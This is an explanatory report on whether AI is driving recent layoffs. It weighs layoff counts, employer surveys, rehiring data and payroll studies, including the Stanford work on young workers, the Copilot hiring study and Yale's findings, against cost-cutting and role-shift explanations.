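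The Federal Reserve Bank of New York surveyed firms in New York and northern New Jersey about AI in August 2025. The results, published in Liberty Street Economics, showed that AI use had risen notably over the year, but very few firms reported layoffs because of it. Firms have little reason to hide AI's role in a survey that doesn't publish their names, so the empty AI boxes on New York's layoff notices were probably mostly accurate for 2025. The surveyed firms expected layoffs due to AI to increase, so the result may not hold for 2026.

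Better official data may come from other states. Connecticut's rules on reporting AI-related layoffs took effect in October 2026, according to Giella. California Governor Gavin Newsom signed a law on 30 September that requires employers to disclose when AI or other automated technology causes a mass layoff. Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* notes that the law leaves existing penalties unchanged, but once it takes effect in July 2027, the state must publish a quarterly summary.

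A bill in New York would go further and require employers to give workers a 90-day transition period if AI caused their job losses "in whole or in substantial part". That wording would define which job losses count, but it would also give employers a financial reason not to admit that AI was the cause.

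## The view that companies are changing which roles they hire for

WION, an Indian English-language news channel, argued that companies are ending some roles and opening others, a change that the count of job cuts does not show. On this view, a company that dismisses 1,000 people may want about as many staff as before, but with different skills. AI can contribute to the cuts without doing the dismissed workers' tasks, for example if customers now want AI projects instead of the software work those people did.

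The staffing firm Robert Half makes a similar case in *The AI hiring paradox*, which compares AI to the accounting program QuickBooks. QuickBooks moved accountants from data entry to analysis and advice but did not eliminate them. In the firm's survey of more than 2,000 US hiring managers, 54% expected AI to bring a net increase in jobs at their organisation over the next two years, and 23% expected a decrease. However, Robert Half earns money when companies hire, and hiring managers may not know about cuts that executives are planning.

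Some companies have described their own layoffs this way. Fortune (2025) reported that Autodesk, which makes design software, cut 1,350 jobs partly to move resources into AI, and that Tata Consultancy Services presented its 12,000 cuts as part of becoming "future-ready". Tata's description could apply to almost any layoff. Autodesk's explanation also fits the cost-cutting view, since moving resources into AI can mean either hiring AI engineers or paying for more computing power. Hiring for new roles after the layoffs would be better evidence.

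### Accenture's retraining policy

Accenture went further in September 2025, when it adopted a policy of letting go staff it thought it could not retrain. The Irish Times lists the firm among the big employers that cited AI as at least part of the reason for job cuts. But under this policy, Accenture chooses whom to let go based on whether they can learn the work it now sells, not whether AI can do their old work. Employees could still lose their jobs if clients stopped paying for their work, even if no AI system could do it.

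Accenture itself decides who cannot be retrained, which weakens the argument. Retraining costs money, so a company that wants to save has a reason to give up on people early. Accenture may say there is "no way to retrain" someone when retraining would cost more than it is willing to pay.

Accenture pays to train some of its staff. Free Press Journal's *AI Reshuffle* (2026) reports that Accenture engineers are among the first students at Claude Frontier Academy, a $100 million programme in which the AI company Anthropic plans to train 10,000 engineers by the end of 2027. Each student spends 12 weeks leading an AI project at their own employer. The students were presumably strong engineers already, so the course is little guide to how long an administrator would need. According to another of the newspaper's reports, Infosys, an Indian competitor, planned to move up to a third of its workforce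 into AI roles. If Infosys manages that, it will be harder to believe that a firm like Accenture had no alternative to dismissing thousands of people.

### How thousands of cuts can leave headcount almost unchanged

A company's headcount depends on more than its layoffs:

staff at the end = staff at the start − dismissals − resignations and retirements + hires

Suppose a company with 20,000 employees dismisses 2,000 people in customer service and administration. Another 1,000 resign or retire, and the company hires 2,800 engineers and salespeople. It ends the year with 19,800 employees, 1% fewer than it started with. A layoff tracker would record 2,000 job cuts, or 10% of the workforce.

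The combined headcount of India's top five IT companies barely changed in 2025, despite the cuts at Tata Consultancy Services. IBM's workforce grew even as the company automated human resources work.

But two of the companies with the most cuts in 2026 don't fit this view. Oracle's workforce shrank by 13% even with new hires included. Meta cancelled planned hires, and its workforce shrank by more than the number of people it laid off, so its hiring didn't even replace those who left by choice. Meta also moved thousands of employees into AI-related groups, so its mix of roles changed while the company got much smaller.

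Wipro, another large Indian IT firm, is a similar case. *The AI Casualty Ledger* (Tripathi, 2026) reports that Wipro said AI had freed capacity equivalent to 20,000 employees, and that its workforce then shrank by 6,716 in one quarter. If Wipro had found new work for everyone whose time AI freed, it would not have needed to shrink. The fall was about a third of the freed capacity, though other causes, such as weak demand from clients, may explain some of it.

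The best support for WION's argument comes from a Gallup survey of US employees. At organisations that had adopted AI, 34% said their employer was hiring and expanding, compared with 28% at organisations that had not. Employees at AI adopters were also more likely to say their employer was letting people go and shrinking, by 23% to 16%. AI adoption therefore went with more reports of both hiring and firing, but expansion led by almost the same margin, 11 points among adopters and 12 among the rest.

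Gallup's percentages are consistent with companies swapping some roles for others, but also with AI helping some companies grow and leading others to cut, with no company doing both. Organisations that adopt AI may also differ from the rest in other ways, such as size.

### Which roles grew and which shrank

Job postings, which should be more direct evidence, also show a change in the mix of roles. *The AI Layoffs 2026 Reality Check*, from JobsPikr, a company that sells job-posting data, reports that postings for AI engineers rose 654% between the first half of 2024 and the second half of 2025, and that postings for customer service representatives fell 24.9% over 18 months. According to JobsPikr, the companies making cuts were also the ones hiring for AI roles, and customer service was in decline before employers widely cited AI as the cause.

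The two percentages are easy to misread because they are calculated from very different bases. If an employer advertised 10 jobs for AI engineers and 1,000 in customer service, a 654% rise would add 65 postings and a 24.9% fall would remove 249. JobsPikr argues that companies wouldn't hire so many AI engineers to manage a technology that replaces people, but a small team of engineers could automate the work of a much larger support team, and a company that wanted to do this would have to hire the engineers first.

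Consulting firms show the same pattern in more recent data. Openings for forward-deployed engineers at five large firms rose to 1,404 in the year to May 2026, according to the data company Draup, cited by Free Press Journal. These engineers work alongside a customer's staff to fit AI systems to the business. Over the same period, total postings across seven firms fell by about 24%. The mix of roles was changing, but that alone doesn't explain the overall fall. The 1,404 openings are also few compared with the 15,000 jobs that Cognizant alone may cut.

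Employers' plans were more optimistic than their postings. Robert Half's *Two-thirds of U.S. employers plan to increase hiring in second half* (2026) reports that 78% of hiring managers in technology planned to increase permanent hiring in the second half of 2026, the highest share of any field, compared with 52% in administrative and customer support, the lowest. This ranking fits a shift from support work to technical work. The levels are harder to believe, because they would mean that even the weakest field was growing at most employers. Managers answered the survey in April, just before the month with the most AI-attributed cuts on record.

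Entry-level employment has fallen more than the job-cut totals suggest. At large public tech companies, workers aged 21 to 25 made up 15% of staff in January 2023 but only 6.8% in August 2025, according to data from the pay-software company Pave reported by Fortune. Companies could have produced that drop without laying off any young workers. Over those 31 months, about half of the people in a five-year age band would have turned 26, so if the companies had hired nobody under 26 and kept their total staff constant, the share would have fallen to about 7%. In practice they hired some young people and laid off others, but the result was close to a hiring freeze for that age group, which layoff trackers would not have recorded.

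In Robert Half's survey, 35% of hiring managers said they were putting more emphasis on experienced staff over entry-level staff. The firm points out that AI is taking over the data entry, basic analysis and routine customer service that people used to learn a profession by doing.

The Week's *From IT to construction* (2026) attributes substantial cuts in entry-level IT jobs in India to both automation and over-hiring after the pandemic. It also finds job growth in manufacturing, logistics, healthcare and renewable energy. This changes the country's mix of jobs, but it isn't quite the change WION described, because the companies adding jobs are not the ones cutting them.

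Reported layoffs at two multinationals in India don't fit the idea that companies are cutting only routine work. Free Press Journal reported that cuts would affect 300 to 350 of the roughly 700 employees at the sportswear company Adidas's office in Gurgaon, near Delhi, including software engineers, data scientists and data engineers. The office, which opened in 2021, is a global capability center, where a multinational does its own technology and back-office work. If companies were replacing routine jobs with technical ones, one might expect these centers to gain technical roles, and the engineers and data scientists there to be among the safer employees. The newspaper also reported that Oracle's second round of layoffs might affect as many as 3,000 people in India, and that product engineering teams were among the worst hit. Two companies can't establish what is happening at all the multinationals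 in the country.

### Companies that refilled the jobs they cut

Some companies have brought back the same jobs they eliminated. This counts against the claim that AI had taken over the work. It also counts against the simplest form of WION's argument, because a company that refills the same job still needed that role.

Most news reports use a figure from Robert Half's *Navigating the AI era*, which reported that 32% of those who eliminated positions after implementing AI had since added them back. IBTimes UK's *AI Layoffs Backfire as 32% of Bosses Rehire Roles They Thought Robots* (2026) put the figure for finance at 44%. Both figures seem to come from the same April 2026 survey of more than 2,000 US hiring managers.

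Robert Half's 32% is almost certainly a share of the managers who had eliminated positions, though the company elsewhere writes that 3 in 10 employers cut positions and later restored them. If the survey's percentages were shares of all managers, 44% of finance managers would have cut jobs because of AI and then reversed the decision by April, which seems implausible. Canadian HR Reporter's *'AI correction hires' on the rise as Canadian employers reverse course* also gives a similar survey's result, 34%, as a share of the managers who had eliminated positions.

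The 32% is a share of managers, not of jobs, so a manager who cut 50 positions and restored one would count the same as a manager who restored all 50. A restored job also doesn't always mean that AI had failed. Hong (2026), in *'AI rebounding'*, reports that 40% of the managers who reinstated roles said the work needed institutional knowledge that AI couldn't replace, but 39% cited increased business demand, which can require more staff even if a company's AI works as planned.

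Other surveys found higher rates of reversal or regret. *Businesses rush to rehire staff after regretted AI-driven cuts* (Tilo, 2026) covered a February Careerminds survey of 600 human resources professionals whose companies had made layoffs. Among organisations with AI-led layoffs, 32.7% had refilled between a quarter and half of the roles, and 35.6% had refilled more than half. Quartz (2026) cited an Orgvue report in which 55% of the business leaders who had cut jobs as they introduced AI later called the cuts a mistake.

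The least believable result comes from SHL, a company that sells tests for assessing job candidates. Hong reports that 19.1% of SHL's American respondents said AI had replaced them and their employer had then asked them back. Roughly 160 million people work in the US, so if the respondents were typical, this would have happened to about 30 million of them. Challenger linked fewer than 200,000 US job cuts to AI in 2025 and 2026 combined. Either SHL surveyed an unusual group or many respondents took "replaced" to mean something much milder than losing a job.

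Employment records are better evidence than any of these surveys. Axios' *"Boomerang" hires suggest AI layoffs aren't sticking* (2025) reported an analysis of 2.4 million employees at 142 companies by Visier, a workforce software company. About 5.3% of laid-off employees later returned to the same employer, and the rate was rising.

| Source of data | Who or what it covers | What it measured | Result |
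|---|---|---|---|
| Robert Half | US hiring managers who cut roles after adopting AI | Added the roles back | 32% |
| Robert Half's Canadian survey (Canadian HR Reporter) | Canadian hiring managers who did the same | Added the same or very similar roles back | 34% |
| Careerminds (Tilo) | Organisations with AI-led layoffs | Refilled more than half the roles | 35.6% |
| Orgvue (Quartz) | Business leaders who cut jobs because of AI | Called the cuts a mistake | 55% |
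| SHL (Hong) | American respondents | Said AI replaced them and their employer asked them back | 19.1% |
| Visier (Axios) | People laid off for any reason | Returned to the same employer | 5.3% |

Bussewitz (2026) writes in *What to consider if a company that made AI-related job cuts wants* that how common reversals are "is hard to know". Companies have little reason to publicise them, particularly if shareholders liked the original cuts.

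### Commonwealth Bank, Ford and IBM

Commonwealth Bank of Australia is the clearest case of a reversal. In 2025 it replaced customer service staff with an AI voice bot. Al Habtoor Research Centre's *Fired by AI, Rehired by Reality* (2026) reports that the bank cut 45 jobs, and that calls then increased, staff worked overtime, and managers had to answer phones. The bank reversed the cuts and admitted that it "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations", Quartz reported. The case is well documented but tiny. AI has also improved a lot since 2025, so the voice bot's failure is weak evidence about what a bank could automate at the end of 2026.

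Ford hired 350 veteran engineers over three years to train junior staff and reprogram AI tools that weren't working well, according to Rogelberg (2026) in *Ford on why it hired 350 ‘gray beard’ engineers*. SupplyChainBrain's *Ford’s AI Hiccups Lead Carmaker to Rehire ‘Gray Beard’ Engineers* reports that many were former employees and others came from suppliers. Ford's chief operating officer, Kumar Galhotra, said the company had relied increasingly on automated quality systems without getting the results it wanted. Quartz also lists Ford among the companies that reversed AI-driven job cuts, but nothing in these reports or Ford's statements establishes that it had dismissed the engineers because of AI. The former employees may have retired or left for other reasons.

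Ford is a better example of changing roles than of reversed cuts. The veterans run weekly design reviews and correct the AI tools, which is different work from designing parts. Ford also kept the AI and uses one of its camera inspection systems at 33 plants.

IBM announced that it would triple entry-level hiring in the US in 2026 while keeping its AI system, which handled about 94% of human resources requests. Nickle LaMoreaux, its chief human resources officer, said that without new entry-level staff, IBM would have no pipeline of experienced people in three to five years. Her explanation is more convincing than that of Al Habtoor Research Centre, which links the hiring to the 6% of requests that AI couldn't resolve, because IBM planned to hire across all its business units. Forkast describes the plan as a redesign of jobs, not the reversal of a failed project. Without IBM's previous entry-level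 hiring figure, there is no way to tell whether tripling means hundreds of jobs or thousands.

Klarna, which began hiring customer service staff again in 2025, also rejects the word "reversal". According to Forkast, Klarna says that its AI assistant still does the work of more than 800 roles and that the new human agents are part of a premium support pilot. A spokesperson told Hong that the company had hired only a "small number" of them.

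### Who gets the new jobs

Many people can lose their jobs even when a company's headcount is stable. The company that went from 20,000 employees to 19,800 dismissed 2,000 people. If 5.3% of them came back, as in Visier's data, 106 would return and the other 1,894 would have to find work elsewhere, while the company hired about 2,700 other people.

Comparing the surveys also shows a gap between refilled jobs and returning workers. If the layoffs in the Careerminds survey were of similar size, the organisations had refilled at least 26% of the jobs they cut because of AI, about five times the share of laid-off workers who returned in Visier's data. Much of the gap probably comes from companies giving the restored jobs to someone else, though Visier's data are older and cover layoffs for every reason, and human resources staff may have overstated how much they refilled.

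Some companies do rehire workers they laid off. In a first-person account in Fortune (2026), an executive whose company had moved from software consulting to AI wrote that "new priorities required new roles", and that the company hired back a man it had laid off. Workers who are asked back may be able to bargain. Of those in SHL's survey whom employers had asked back, 51% wanted a substantial pay rise and 42% wanted written guarantees of job security. These figures cover only what workers wanted, and SHL's other results are a reason not to put much weight on them.

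The new jobs may also be in another country. Forrester predicted in late 2025 that employers would quietly reverse about half of the layoffs attributed to AI, but that most would hire cheaper workers offshore, according to TechSpot's *The AI boomerang effect* (2026). Moving a support job from Ohio to Manila lowers the company's wage bill without changing its headcount, so in that case the change in roles is also cost-cutting.

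Workers in India do not necessarily gain either. Some people leaving Adidas's office in Gurgaon are staying until 15 December to hand over their work to colleagues, so at least part of that work will continue without them. Anthropic's training programme for engineers, which seems to suit a dismissed data scientist, accepts only people nominated by an employer and runs in San Francisco, New York and London.

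## Where the three views part and what employment data show

The three explanations are hard to tell apart at a single company, because an executive can automate some work, save money and hire for new roles in the same month. Across thousands of companies, they imply different answers about whether the cuts would have happened without AI, whether AI-exposed occupations do worse than similar unexposed ones, and whether the losses exceed the jobs that employers create.

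| Question | AI does the work | Cost-cutting, with AI as the stated reason | Companies change which roles they hire for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would the cuts have happened without AI? | Mostly not | Mostly yes, except where companies cut staff to pay for AI | Some would, because the skills companies need change anyway |
| Do exposed occupations do worse? | Yes, and the gap grows as AI improves | No, cuts follow over-hiring and weak profits | Some do worse and others better, depending on how people use AI in them |
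| Do losses exceed jobs created? | Yes, at least in exposed occupations | Yes, until companies have money to hire again | No, or not by much |

Asking what would have happened without AI doesn't cleanly separate the three views. Without AI, Meta might have kept the 8,000 people it laid off in May because it would have had no AI data centers to pay for, even if no AI system could do their work. Comparing occupations helps, because a company that needs money for chips has no particular reason to dismiss the people whose tasks AI can do. But the comparison can mislead for jobs like recruiting. AI can do much of a recruiter's writing and sorting, and a company that stops hiring needs fewer recruiters whether or not AI does that work.

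### How researchers measure AI exposure

AI exposure measures the share of an occupation's tasks that current AI could do or speed up. Researchers list the tasks, rate each one, and combine the ratings into a score. If AI could do or speed up 12 of an occupation's 20 equally important tasks, the score would be 60%. Researchers then sort occupations by score, often into fifths, and compare how employment changed in each group. If employment fell 5% in exposed occupations and rose 4% in unexposed ones, the gap would be 9 percentage points.

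That gap is the effect of AI only if the two groups would otherwise have followed the same trend, which is a strong assumption. Exposed occupations are mostly office jobs that require a degree and often allow remote work. Anything else that hurt graduates or remote workers after 2022 would look like an effect of AI.

A score also describes what AI could do, not what employers use it for. Some researchers therefore use AI companies' records of what people ask their models to do. TechEquity, an advocacy group, reviewed 28 widely cited publications in *AI & Jobs* and objected that many studies treat such data as sufficient on their own. It counted 13 that found AI was causing significant job displacement or would do so. Researchers now have a government alternative, because the US Bureau of Labor Statistics published its own list in August, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories*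 (2026).

### Young workers on US payrolls

The most detailed comparison of this kind is a Stanford study, *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026). It used records from the payroll company ADP that cover 3.5 to 5 million US employees a month at the same set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. The study found no sign of widespread job losses from AI. Employment in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI grew by about 4% after November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, compared with 6% for the whole sample.

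Workers aged 22 to 25 did much worse. In the two most exposed fifths of occupations their employment fell by about 11%, while in the other three fifths it grew by about 10%. For every 100 young workers in exposed occupations in 2022, there would have been 110 in June 2026 if their group had kept pace, and there were 89:

89 ÷ 110 ≈ 0.81, or 19% fewer

Experienced workers showed no comparable gap between exposed and unexposed occupations.

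An earlier version of the study, with data to July 2025, put the gap at 13%. Comparing 13% with 19% overstates how quickly the gap grew, because the 13% came from a regression that adjusted for what was happening at each firm. By the simpler measure, the gap was already 15% in July 2025.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Anthropic's records of how people use its model, Claude, to separate occupations where people mostly hand tasks over to AI from those where they mostly use it to help with their own work. Employment of 22 to 25-year-olds fell by about 10% for each standard deviation increase in automation (a standard deviation is a typical distance from the average). Employment was flat or rising where people mostly used AI for help, especially among older workers. Cost-cutting alone would not produce this pattern. The view that AI does the work predicts the fall, and the view that companies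 are changing which roles they hire for predicts the whole pattern.

The other result is that the gap came from reduced hiring, which counts against a simple reading of the layoff totals. Workers were leaving or losing their jobs less often than before, and among young people this drop was at least as large in highly exposed occupations as in the least exposed ones. If employers were dismissing young people because AI could do their work, the drop should have been smaller in the highly exposed occupations. However, Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a California study that found suggestive evidence of more layoffs among exposed graduates, so layoffs may have played a part in some places.

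### Interest rates, degrees and the pandemic

The main rival explanation is interest rates. According to the think tank Brookings, Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet found that job postings fell more in occupations exposed to AI, but that the fall began in 2022, before ChatGPT was public. They think the timing fits rising interest rates better than AI. Frank and colleagues found similar results.

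The Stanford researchers tested this by adding a measure of how sensitive each occupation is to interest rates. The gap between young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations and those in the least exposed stayed at 18 percentage points. The test is limited because the measure comes from rate changes before 2020 and mostly reflects effects on industries that make goods, so it may miss how higher rates affected software companies. Their better argument is that the gap kept widening for more than three years, while rates levelled off and then fell.

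The pandemic explains part of the decline. Exposed occupations gained about 13 points relative to unexposed ones between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, then lost about 30. About 13 points of that loss reversed the pandemic gain, and this reversal was roughly complete by November 2022. The other 17 points need a different explanation, possibly AI.

Education is a harder problem for the study. When the researchers accounted for the share of graduates in each occupation, the 18-point gap halved to 9. When they also accounted for interest rates and remote work, it fell to 8 points and was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. It isn't obvious which number to prefer. If AI is best at the kind of knowledge people learn from textbooks, removing the effect of education also removes some of the effect of AI. If something else hurt graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, the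 smaller number is closer to the truth.

The most serious limit is that the gap is much smaller in national data. Between 2022 and 2024 it was 13.2 points in the ADP sample but 2.2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, with a margin of error that includes zero. The Stanford researchers wrote in a summary of the revised study, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), that the discrepancy is concentrated in education, health care and public administration, and that part of it reflects recent changes to how the Census Bureau weights the survey. The ADP sample also overrepresents large firms. So the 19% describes young people at the firms in the sample fairly well, but it may be far too high for the whole country.

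Other evidence on young Americans is consistent with the payroll data. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that initial employment fell by 5 percentage points among new graduates from the most AI-exposed majors, and that their earnings fell by 13%, partly because more of them went into lower-paying sectors. The paper groups graduates by major, so a general decline in the value of a degree is a less likely explanation.

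The evidence is weaker outside the US. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) reports that the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, found that the role of AI language models in young people's difficulties "appears to be limited", and that the European Central Bank attributes the weakness in the euro area to an ordinary economic slowdown. *Will AI Replace Juniors* (2026) cites studies that found falling employment or hiring among young workers exposed to AI in both Sweden and the US, but also a study that found a much weaker effect after accounting for remote work. The Stanford team ran a similar test on its payroll data and still found an effect of AI exposure, so the disagreement probably comes from differences in the data.

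### What an AI coding assistant did to hiring

A better way to find out what would have happened without AI is to compare companies that adopted it early with similar companies that adopted it later. But companies choose when to adopt AI, which complicates the comparison. The Irish Times mentions a paper in which the companies that used AI most intensively hired 10% more workers than before they adopted it, but companies that were already growing may have bought AI sooner.

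*AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (Raymond and Dillon, 2026) avoids this problem. It studies 5,414 multinational firms that already stored and managed their code on GitHub, Microsoft's platform, before the AI coding assistant GitHub Copilot became available to businesses in January 2023. Each firm reviews its GitHub contract on a regular schedule, and buying Copilot was easier during a review because the lawyers, security staff and buyers were already meeting. The firms had set these schedules before Copilot existed, so some got it earlier than others for reasons unrelated to their hiring plans.

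A year after a review, firms were 20 percentage points more likely to have Copilot than firms not yet reviewed, and they hired 7.6% fewer technical staff a month. The review led only a minority of firms to adopt Copilot, so the drop in hiring at those firms must be several times larger. Raymond and Dillon estimate it at 29%, which would take an average firm from about 55 technical hires a quarter to about 39.

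They found no meaningful change in separations, which include layoffs and resignations. The reviews also made no difference to technical hiring before Copilot's launch or to accountant hiring after it, as one would expect if Copilot was the cause.

Hiring of junior software engineers fell the most, by roughly 40%. Firms hired as many experienced engineers as before, but those they hired had about 1.3 more years of experience and were more likely to have a master's degree or doctorate. The share of junior technical hires who went into mostly coding roles fell from 72% to 52%. This supports the view that companies are changing which roles they hire for, though they did not offset the drop in coding jobs by hiring more people into other junior roles.

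Raymond and Dillon also found no evidence that firms shifted hiring towards India after adopting Copilot, despite fears that AI will help companies move work there. If anything, hiring slowed a little more in India than at headquarters.

AI was far from the only reason for weak hiring, though. At firms that didn't adopt Copilot during the study, monthly hiring still fell from 2.7% of staff to 1.8% between January 2022 and December 2024, a drop of a third. Raymond and Dillon estimate that wider economic conditions explain at least half of the fall in technical hiring after 2022. So technical hiring would have fallen a lot without AI, but probably not as far.

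Dillon works for Microsoft's research arm, so her employer has an interest in the result, although a finding that Copilot closes off entry-level jobs is unlikely to help Microsoft sell it. A bigger limitation is that the data end in June 2025. Copilot mostly suggested code and answered questions then, whereas agents can now do software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The effect on hiring is probably larger by now, and the finding about separations may no longer hold.

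### How employment falls without a layoff

Suppose a department of 1,000 engineers loses 120 people a year to resignations and retirements, and normally hires 120 to replace them. If hiring falls by 29%, it hires only 85. The department shrinks by 35 people a year, or 3.5%, but a layoff tracker records zero because nobody was laid off. The people affected are the applicants who would have got those 35 jobs, and they can't know that they were affected.

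At the firms in the Copilot study, the effect on total staff was much smaller than in this example. Sixteen fewer hires a quarter is about 0.2% of an average workforce of 8,000, and Raymond and Dillon found no change in the number of technical staff within a year. But about 62% of the 5,414 firms had adopted Copilot by mid-2025. If each of them made 16 fewer technical hires a quarter, the total would be about 215,000 fewer hires a year, more than the 176,000 job cuts in the Indian reports. This is only a rough illustration. The estimate applies to firms that adopted Copilot earlier because of a review, and other adopters may have reacted differently.

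Employers in the US information sector, which includes tech and media, hired 72,000 people in October 2025, nearly 44% fewer than in January 2022, according to official figures reported by Scheid (2025). At about 56,000 fewer hires a month, the shortfall would reach 176,000 in just over three months. However, January 2022 was close to the peak of the pandemic hiring boom, and people quit less often when few companies are hiring, so employment fell by much less than 56,000 a month.

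*Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) separates the effects of reduced hiring and layoffs in a computer simulation where AI workers that cost 70% of a human wage compete with people for jobs. Human employment fell by 12.2 workers. When the researchers made dismissals so expensive that no firm used them, employment still fell by 5.0, because AI filled openings that would otherwise have gone to people. Reduced hiring therefore accounted for about 40% of the loss and layoffs for the rest. A simulation cannot establish what real companies do, but layoffs dominated in this one, unlike in the Copilot study, because AI was cheap and could fill a whole position. If real AI systems come closer to meeting those conditions, companies could shift from reducing hiring to laying people off.

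Some companies already seem to be planning for fewer staff. Goldman Sachs economists reviewed what nearly all companies in the S&P 500 share index said about their results for the third quarter of 2025. Companies that discussed AI in connection with their workforce had sharply reduced their job openings that year, Fortune (2025) reported, but the economists found little sign that AI had caused many layoffs. Revelio Labs' *AI Labor Market Tracker* (2026) also found weaker demand for new staff in highly exposed occupations, particularly at junior levels. These findings can't rule out that companies with other reasons to stop hiring also tend to talk about AI.

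### What the Yale Budget Lab found

The Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research centre, has been the most prominent source of doubt about AI job losses. In 2025 its researchers examined how the mix of occupations in the US changed over the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. They reasoned in an article for Brookings that if AI were automating jobs at scale, the share of people working in the occupations most exposed to it should fall. They found that the shares of workers in jobs with high, medium and low exposure had hardly changed.

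More recent work by the Budget Lab is less reassuring but still finds no clear effect of AI. The Irish Times reported that layoffs in the US information sector had been rising since December 2025, but the researchers could not link the rise directly to AI. They found little difference in wages, job growth or hiring between occupations exposed to AI and other occupations. EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that the Budget Lab repeated the analysis on 14 October 2026 and again found no clear link between AI use and employment.

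The timing of the rise in layoffs doesn't show which view is right. Jack Dorsey of Block said AI models became much more capable in December 2025, but tech companies were also planning record spending on data centers at about that time. Martha Gimbel of the Budget Lab has suggested another reason companies name AI as a cause of layoffs. She told Fortune (2026) that it spares them from telling investors about trouble with tariffs, falling immigration and policy uncertainty.

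The Yale and Stanford results are easier to reconcile than the headlines suggest. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of the Stanford sample, and about 57% of them were in the exposed occupations in 2022. A 19% shortfall in that group comes to about 1% of all employment:

10% × 57% × 19% ≈ 1.1%

A change of that size, spread over more than three years, would be very hard to see in the national mix of occupations, especially since employment of workers aged 35 to 49 in the same occupations grew by about 10%. Yale's results are good evidence against mass displacement, but its method is too coarse to detect what the Stanford researchers found.

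Unemployment figures have a similar gap. SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, calculated that the unemployment rate had risen since 2022 by 0.77 percentage points in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI and by 0.85 points in the least exposed fifth. This is evidence against large numbers of layoffs caused by AI. But these statistics classify unemployed people by their last job, so neither group includes graduates who have never had a job, and new graduates are the people most affected by slower hiring.

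*The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), written for the investment firm Apollo, compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025 using data on actual AI use. It found no detectable effect on employment but slower growth in real wages in exposed occupations. The Stanford researchers instead found that the adjustment came through employment, with little difference in base pay. Apollo's averages cover workers of all ages, which could hide a fall in employment among young workers. The disagreement about pay is harder to explain, though the Stanford data leave out bonuses and shares, which matter most in well-paid exposed jobs.

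Oxford Economics pointed out in January that output per worker should be growing faster if companies were automating large numbers of jobs, and it wasn't. This test can only detect a large effect. If AI had replaced 176,000 of the roughly 160 million people who work in the US, with no loss of output, output per worker would have risen by about 0.1%, which is too little to distinguish from normal variation. The lack of a productivity boom therefore shows that AI hadn't replaced millions of workers by January, but not whether companies like Block were telling the truth.

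### Jobs lost and jobs created

US employers created more jobs than they ended overall, but not in office work. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, reported that white-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. Openings in other fields, such as nursing, are of little help to laid-off product managers. The fall in office employment is also hard to reconcile with the view that companies are only changing which roles they hire for, because new office jobs should then have replaced the old ones.

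Their source was a report by the Burning Glass Institute, a labour market research group, and RAISE US, a group that former US Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo co-founded. The report estimated that the US had about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than the 33.4 million it would have had if the 2005 to 2019 trend had continued. The researchers wrote that the missing workers "aren't being laid off" but were never hired. They cautioned that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may also have contributed to the gap.

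The 1.5 million is more than eight times the worldwide total in the Indian reports, but the two can't be compared directly because the first is the distance from a trend line and the second is a count of announced job cuts. The estimate also depends on the assumption that white-collar work would have kept growing at its old pace for seven years, which there is no strong reason to expect. The fall of 700,000 since April 2023 is more reliable because it doesn't depend on a trend.

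The losses were concentrated in certain industries and sped up in 2026. Payrolls in US finance and information fell by an average of 28,000 a month, according to The Straits Times' *Tech, finance sectors in US losing 28,000 jobs monthly show AI impact* (2026), published in July. At that rate the two sectors would lose a net 176,000 jobs in a little over six months. Human Resources Director's *Tech's jobs recession isn't over, and August's data proves it* (2026) reported that the information sector alone lost 23,000 jobs in August, compared with an average of 8,000 a month over the previous year. The direction was clear, although a single month can be a fluke. These sectors also adopted AI fastest, but tech companies had also over-hired and had data center bills to pay.

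Elsewhere the labour market looked healthy. In one week of July, fewer Americans filed new claims for unemployment benefits than in any week since 1969, according to The Irish Times. That is hard to reconcile with AI layoffs large enough to matter nationally, but it is consistent with a hiring slowdown, because people who have never had a job mostly can't claim benefits.

Executives' forecasts also imply that unfilled jobs will matter more than layoffs. In the National Bureau of Economic Research paper, executives expected AI to reduce headcount by 0.7% over three years. Across 160 million US workers, that is about 1.1 million jobs, or 31,000 a month. Challenger, Gray and Christmas linked about 13,000 US cuts a month to AI in 2026. If the executives are right and their firms are typical, most of the reduction would have to come from somewhere other than announced AI layoffs. Neither assumption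 is safe, since the survey included European executives and predates the sharp rise in AI-attributed cuts that began in March.

A net loss in 2026 would not necessarily be permanent. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) argues that a new technology's job losses come before its job gains, because existing companies cut staff soon after they automate, while much of the new employment comes from companies that enter later. The paper tracks employment at both kinds of company in US Census data going back to 1978 and finds that each group of new firms kept about 80% of its initial employment. If AI follows the same pattern, counts made in 2026 will look worse than the eventual result. But it may not, because new companies can also use AI from their first day and hire very few people.

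### Call centers and where their workers went

Customer service is the occupation where one would most expect AI to replace people, and employment there is now falling worldwide. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026, put global call center headcount 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Of Revelio's 70 quarter-end readings since 2009, only the last eight were lower than a year earlier, and the most recent fall was the steepest.

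Offshoring alone doesn't explain the decline, even though the decline began in high-income countries. If companies had only moved the work, the worldwide total would have stayed about the same. Revelio also found that call center employment in middle-income countries used to rise in line with other office and administrative work. After ChatGPT's release, call center employment stalled or shrank while the rest of white-collar work kept growing. A general slowdown or higher interest rates would probably have affected both.

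This is some of the better evidence for the view that AI does the work, but it isn't proof. Revelio's comparison relies on timing, and customers had already been moving from phone calls to apps and websites for years. TP, a large call center operator, expects to save €150 million to €170 million a year from a programme that combines AI with other cost reductions, and it doesn't separate the savings from each. A fall of 5.3% in about two and a half years is also modest for an occupation that Forrester thinks AI could halve by 2030.

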